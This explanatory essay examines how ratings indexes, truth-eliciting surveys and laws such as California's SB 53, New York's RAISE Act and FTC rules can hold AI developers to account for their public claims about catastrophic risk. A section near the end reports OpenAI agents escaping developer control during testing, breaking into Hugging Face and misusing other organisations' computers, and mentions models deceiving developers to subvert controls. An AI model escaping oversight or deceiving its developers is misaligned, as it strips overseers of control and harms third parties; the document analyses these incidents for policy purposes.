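Few customers will read 186 pages, and ratings are meant to save them from having to. The Future of Life Institute's latest index, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents and news reports up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

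One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers how often, specifically and prominently a company and its leaders publicly discuss the potential for catastrophe, and whether they base what they say on evidence. The indicator has no grade of its own. The table shows each company's overall grade, its grade for the area that includes the indicator, and what the institute recorded about its public statements on extreme risks.

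| Company | Overall | Information sharing and public messaging | Public statements about extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Among the most consistent and proactive |
| OpenAI | C | B− | Occasional; Altman has become more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | Regular from DeepMind's leaders, not from Google's |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Muted in the past, more since 2025 |
| Z.ai | D− | D | Some from its leaders, none from the company |
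| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | Rare |
| xAI | F | D | Frequent from Musk, none from the company |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | A little more than before |
| Mistral | F | D− | Leaders dismiss the danger |

Public statements count for very little in the overall grade. They would make up a sixtieth of it if an expert gave equal weight to the ten indicators in their area.

The indicator also rewards warnings more clearly than accuracy. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that little scientific evidence supports talk of existential risk, while the entry for Anthropic includes Amodei's 25% estimate. The evidence the institute gave its experts is mostly quotations like these, with no attempt to establish whose estimate is better.

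The institute also has its own views on what companies should do. Two of the ten indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organized, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Someone who opposes such a ban has reason to discount the grades a little. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful.

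The index is more useful for comparing what companies say with what they do. The experts saw a gap between DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis's public statements and the political conduct of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy." They also noted that xAI was silent on most policy questions even though Musk personally supported a California safety bill. Readers can check such comparisons without knowing how dangerous AI is.

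### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, not on how dangerous their models are. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check whether each company discloses 100 items, such as where training data came from and how much computing power a model used. A company can score well even if the facts it discloses are unflattering.

In the latest edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The average for all 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

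The fall is partly due to a harder test. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. They also rated some secretive companies for the first time. But companies that had been rated before also did worse. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had published a year earlier.

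### Did ratings change what companies do?

The best evidence that outside ratings led companies to disclose more comes from the transparency index's 2024 edition. The researchers had used only public information the year before, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and discussed the answers with them for months. Every company rated in both years disclosed something new, and on average companies made information public for 16.6 of the 100 items. The index was most likely the reason, because the new facts appeared in reports written for it.

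Some of this information was easy to give. Several companies, for example, clarified that they had not used human labor to create training data. The gains also didn't last. For the 2025 edition, the researchers had to gather the information on six companies, including Anthropic, themselves.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid an especially low score but gain nothing from a high one. That would fit the utilities Kim and Lyon studied, which also adjusted to their audience. However, five companies with similar trade secrets and lawsuits might publish similar amounts even if nobody ranked them.

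The Future of Life Institute openly aims at "creating reputational pressure" on companies, but the companies' grades show little sign that the pressure is working. Of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, only Meta improved, while four got worse and three stayed the same. Meta had changed the leadership of its AI work and faced new legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, either of which could explain its better grade. The four leading American developers also weakened their pause pledges while the institute was grading them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is weakening before governments have replaced it.

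More companies seem willing to talk to the institute. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. Five also answered in July 2026, although xAI had stopped. Answering earns credit in the index, so it is one of the easiest ways for a company to improve its grade.

Grading may still have had an effect, since companies might have retreated further without it. Raters could find out more by telling a randomly chosen half of the companies about a new indicator a year in advance, then comparing the two halves. With only nine or 13 companies, though, even a large effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

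### Measuring silence

Ratings mostly start from what companies publish. Saeri and colleagues used a list of 24 AI risks and looked for the ones that companies left out. They searched the websites of the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model screened almost 14,000 results, and people decided which documents to include. The model then marked every passage that acknowledged one of the risks, and people checked the finding for each company and each risk, 4,800 in all. The researchers also emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied.

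Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. The study's estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, which implies about 65% for those ranked from 101 to 1,000.

A company may have a good reason to say nothing about a risk that hardly affects it, so the researchers compared the documents with the opinions of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts ranked dangerous capabilities, competition at the expense of safety and the concentration of power among the most severe risks, and almost no company acknowledged any of them. Companies in more vulnerable industries were somewhat more likely to mention a risk, but the companies that the experts held most responsible for dealing with it were no more likely to mention it than other companies.

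The method is a limited test of honesty. A company is counted as acknowledging a danger if its annual report includes one dull sentence about it, but as silent if it works hard on the danger without mentioning it. The results also depend on which risks are chosen, since a critic who thinks the experts exaggerate will see nothing wrong with a company leaving out the risks those experts fear most.

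The same grid would work for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers missing from the sample. A journalist who doesn't know how likely a risk is could still ask why one developer didn't mention it when four of its rivals did.

### Scoring honest opinions

Another approach is to pay people for honest estimates of risks that nobody can yet verify. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the US government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge them a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on how dangerous experts, including the developers, think the run is. Developers would want to give low estimates, so Trout would score the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method published by the psychologist Drazen Prelec in 2004.

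Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will choose each possible answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Its information score is

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the predicted share is a kind of average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of the experts put the risk of a certain disaster above 10%, and they had predicted that only 20% would. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An answer that 10% of them gave when they had predicted 20% scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The government can calculate these scores on the day the survey closes, without waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

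The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose that either 60% or 20% of experts have seen something worrying, and that both cases are equally likely beforehand. An expert who has seen something worrying will think the 60% case more likely, and will predict that half of all experts are worried. One who has seen nothing will predict that a third are. Each therefore expects the others to underestimate how many people share her opinion. If everyone else is honest, these are the average scores the two experts can expect:

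| | If she answers honestly | If she lies |
|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Unworried expert | +0.05 | −0.28 |

This method works less well with few respondents. If five developers took part, each answer would change the share of respondents giving that answer by 20 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points if 500 took part. In the group of five, an answer that everyone expected from 20% of respondents would score zero if one developer gave it and 0.69 if two did, so one other developer's choice could affect a developer's score more than anything that developer knew.

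Developers' shared interest in low fees is a more serious problem, because the scoring rewards honesty only if most other respondents are honest. If every respondent agreed to answer "below 1%" and to predict that everyone else would do the same, the actual and predicted shares would both be 100% and each respondent would score zero. They would pay less for insurance and, if the scoring were zero-sum, would lose nothing as a group.

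Trout suggests that the government pay developers so much for a good score that lying isn't worthwhile. In the example above, a worried developer who lies gives up about 0.30 points. If the lie saved it $50 million in fees, the government would have to pay more than $160 million per point to keep it honest. Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, which would cost less. But the estimate would still affect its rivals' fees, so the developer would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

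To stop respondents from coordinating, Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward people who report it. Most respondents would also be independent experts. But independence may be hard to achieve because Trout wants to spend the fees on safety research, which many of the best-informed experts do for a living. Higher risk estimates would therefore mean more money for their field.

Even if every respondent answered honestly, a survey would measure only what people believe. If a developer had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months without noticing, 500 sincere experts would all have assumed the filters were on when they gave their estimates.

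## What can law require developers to say?

A government can order a company to hand over test records and internal messages, which raters and surveyed experts can't get, and then sue if this evidence contradicts what the company told the public. Even so, Baum expected the law to do little to stop misleading claims about superintelligence.

### Baum's doubts and the tobacco case

Baum's example was *United States v. Philip Morris*, in which a court held nine tobacco companies and two trade organizations responsible for conspiring to deceive the public about smoking. The case lasted from 1999 to 2009, including the appeal. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute paper argues that AI may change too much over such a long period for a court to determine which claims are correct. Baum also thought that nobody could establish the facts about a future technology as rigorously as the link between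 tobacco and cancer. And a superintelligence might transform the world so much that current legal systems no longer mattered.

The judge ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, including an admission that they had designed cigarettes to be more addictive. The companies fought over the wording for years, and the first statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, 18 years after the suit began. Still, the court did make them tell the public what they had long denied. It had decades of medical research to rely on, and internal documents showing what executives knew.

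The government had to bring that case under a racketeering law. Since 2018, several legislatures have written rules specifically about what AI developers publish.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Anthropic supported, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

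A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control.

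The framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it uses outside evaluators. The company chooses its own answers but must follow what it publishes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore drop a promise to pause training as long as it explains why. The duty to comply gives its lawyers another reason to keep promises vague.

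Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could later read it.

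Under SB 53, a frontier developer also may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it handles that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The ban seems to cover interviews and advertisements, because it isn't limited to official reports. It applies to exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance, whereas securities law almost never penalizes a company for warning too much.

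The ban exempts anything a company said in good faith, as long as saying it was "reasonable under the circumstances." This exception comes close to requiring both sincerity and accuracy. An executive who sincerely believed the risk was zero, but had never looked at the company's test results, would meet only the good-faith condition.

The definition of a frontier model may become outdated. If a company learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, its statements about that model would fall outside the ban. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the state's review of these definitions.

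### A small fine and a chance of getting caught

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that broke the ban would apparently face no penalty under it. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

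A $1 million fine would hardly change the incentive to lie for the company in the earlier example, which would gain $200 million by understating a risk and lose $1 billion if someone exposed the lie. Without a fine, lying is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 20%. A $1 million fine would lower that threshold to 200/1,001, or 19.98%, and the original $10 million maximum would lower it to 19.8%. The fine could be larger if the company repeated the lie and each repetition counted as a violation, but SB 53 would probably do more good by making exposure more likely.

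*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's SB 53 is weak because it has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough."

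*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favorable. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies by trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to check their claims. But like the previous assessment, it finds the checking incomplete, and it concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

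### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

SB 53 stops frontier developers from using contracts or company policies to keep certain employees quiet, and from retaliating if they speak. These protections apply when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

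SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority over the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or the public, so it wouldn't protect an employee who posted a warning on X, as Jacob Coxon did. The 2024 Right to Warn letter had asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels failed, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

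The law also protects only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

The earlier example of a secret memo shows why numbers matter. If each of 1,000 employees who had read it had a one in 4,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak was about 22%. Suppose that legal protection doubles an employee's willingness to report the memo. If it covers all 1,000 readers, the chance of exposure rises to 39%. If it covers only 50 of them, it rises to 23%. (The 50 might know more than the rest, which would make their reports more useful.)

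Even a whistleblower's successful report may not reach the public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. Customers and investors might learn of a lie only if the attorney general acted on the report.

### Does banning false statements encourage silence?

An online commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since a company that declines to discuss the subject in an interview can't say anything false about it. The commenter thought the danger was greatest when a company's honest view went against prevailing opinion, as happened with COVID-19, because others would then be more likely to call the view false.

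Another participant replied that this would be a problem if the ban stood alone, but that SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject entirely. The first commenter accepted that this might make the law beneficial overall but pointed out that nothing requires a company to discuss catastrophe on podcasts or in blog posts, where the incentive to stay silent remains.

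Both are right, but the ban has not stopped developers from talking publicly about risk. It was in force throughout 2026, when the heads of several leading developers called for a slowdown and Anthropic's staff talked openly about extinction. An attorney general is also more likely to sue over false reassurance than over an excessive warning, so the ban may discourage reassurance most. However, nobody outside the companies can tell how much lawyers have cut from their statements.

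The public learns least from mandatory publication about unreleased models. A large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, but those summaries are confidential. Legislators removed them from the public disclosure requirements before passing the bill. Yet several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests, and the public had to rely on what companies chose to disclose about them.

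### The attack that SB 53 didn't cover

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls also counts, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly analysis.

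The ban on false statements has no such threshold. A developer that doesn't have to report an escape may still break the law by claiming that its models never escape, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk or how the company manages that risk.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The cover of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. In an earlier advisory on AI, the California Attorney General's Office explained that legislators deliberately wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly enough to cover new forms of deception as well as familiar ones.

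The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. But OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' computers. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state can produce the assurances and the monitoring records, a judge can compare them without deciding anything about superintelligence.

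Another allegation is harder to assess. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. Disclosing 27 would be deceptive if OpenAI had implied that the list was complete, but it isn't deceptive in itself, since a company might leave out trivial incidents.

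Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reported that OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This response doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and courts can count a misleading message to many people as many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation. If a judge counted violations similarly here, this old law could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53.

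Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. The complaint names Altman personally as well as five OpenAI entities and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Personal liability could make executives more careful, because they would still be liable if a lie came to light after they left the company. The Florida Attorney General's Office bases its allegations about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and makes all others "upon information and belief", since anyone can read the statements but the state has to obtain evidence of what happened inside the company.

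California sued about four months after the attack, a much faster start than in the Philip Morris tobacco case. But that case took seven years to go from complaint to ruling, and at that pace a court would decide California's case in 2033.

### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the act required. It was narrower than California's ban because it didn't cover interview remarks unrelated to those documents and because the state had to prove the developer acted knowingly. But it expressly covered omissions, which California's ban does not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December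 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

The European Union relies more on private disclosure to a regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter send their frameworks and detailed reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks. The code has no general ban on misleading the public about catastrophe. But under the EU's AI Act, a developer that gives the European Commission false information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

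European officials may therefore learn more than California's public does, but European customers learn less and can't tell whether a company's advertisements match its reports.

### When a commercial claim is deceptive

The main federal rule is older and broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect a choice such as whether to buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company intended to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

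This test works well for specific claims about current products. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had measured 53% accuracy on general text. The test works less well for boasts like "The world's most thoughtful AI," which reasonable buyers don't take as fact.

The test would be much harder to apply to an executive's essay on human extinction. The FTC would have to show that the essay was likely to affect what consumers bought, and few subscribers seem to choose a chatbot based on its maker's long-term forecasts. The US Constitution also protects political speech far more strongly than advertising, and an essay urging Congress to act looks like political speech.

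The FTC's penalties are limited too. After a company's first deceptive claim, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and it can seek large fines mainly if the company breaks that order.

### What the FTC has confirmed

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology might pose to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The confirmation came one day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

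The FTC's confirmation concerned risks to consumers and doesn't establish that the agency suspects the companies of lying. The agency can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. This doesn't require a false statement, so releasing a dangerous product could be unfair even if the company had described it honestly.

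The FTC could still reasonably investigate deception, because it has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive and could apply the same reasoning to safety promises. The companies' new White House pledges might then become legally risky if they were specific enough to show that a company had broken them. That risk could lead companies to keep their promises or make fewer of them.

On the day the FTC confirmed its inquiry, California served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a separate investigation, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

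### A test that never happened and a forecast that failed

Suppose a developer publishes a claim that, before releasing a new model, it tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also publishes an estimate that the model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The developer never ran the test, and in the fourth year the model contributes to a catastrophe. California sues over both statements under SB 53.

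| What California needs to establish | "We tested the model" | "The risk is about 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| That the statement was false or misleading | The company has no results, and no employee remembers a test | The catastrophe alone can't prove it, because events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen |
| When it could have established this | On the day of publication | Perhaps never |
| That the good-faith exception doesn't apply | The people responsible for testing knew there had been no test | A memo shows that executives believed 10%, or that they ignored alarming results |

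The false claim about the test is a straightforward case. The company would struggle to show good faith, though it might have a defense if a contractor had sent it forged results that it had good reason to trust.

The catastrophe is evidence against the forecast, because a true risk of 10% would have made it ten times as likely as a true risk of 1%. But it doesn't show what the company knew four years earlier, and SB 53 protects a reasonable estimate that turns out badly. If the company had studied the question carefully and sincerely concluded that the risk was 1%, it should win. Legislators would be unwise to change this, because a company penalized for every failed forecast would stop making them.

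A forecast is easier to challenge legally if the company gives reasons for it. If a company wrote that the risk was 1% "because three outside laboratories found no dangerous abilities," investigators could check with the laboratories. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise publishing only the number. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to summarize their risk assessments and the results.

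American courts are more willing to let governments require companies to state uncontroversial facts than opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, finding that they probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a law requiring it to publish an estimate of the risk of human extinction. A law that required developers to publish only the estimates they had already made would probably be easier to defend, but a developer could avoid it by not making any.
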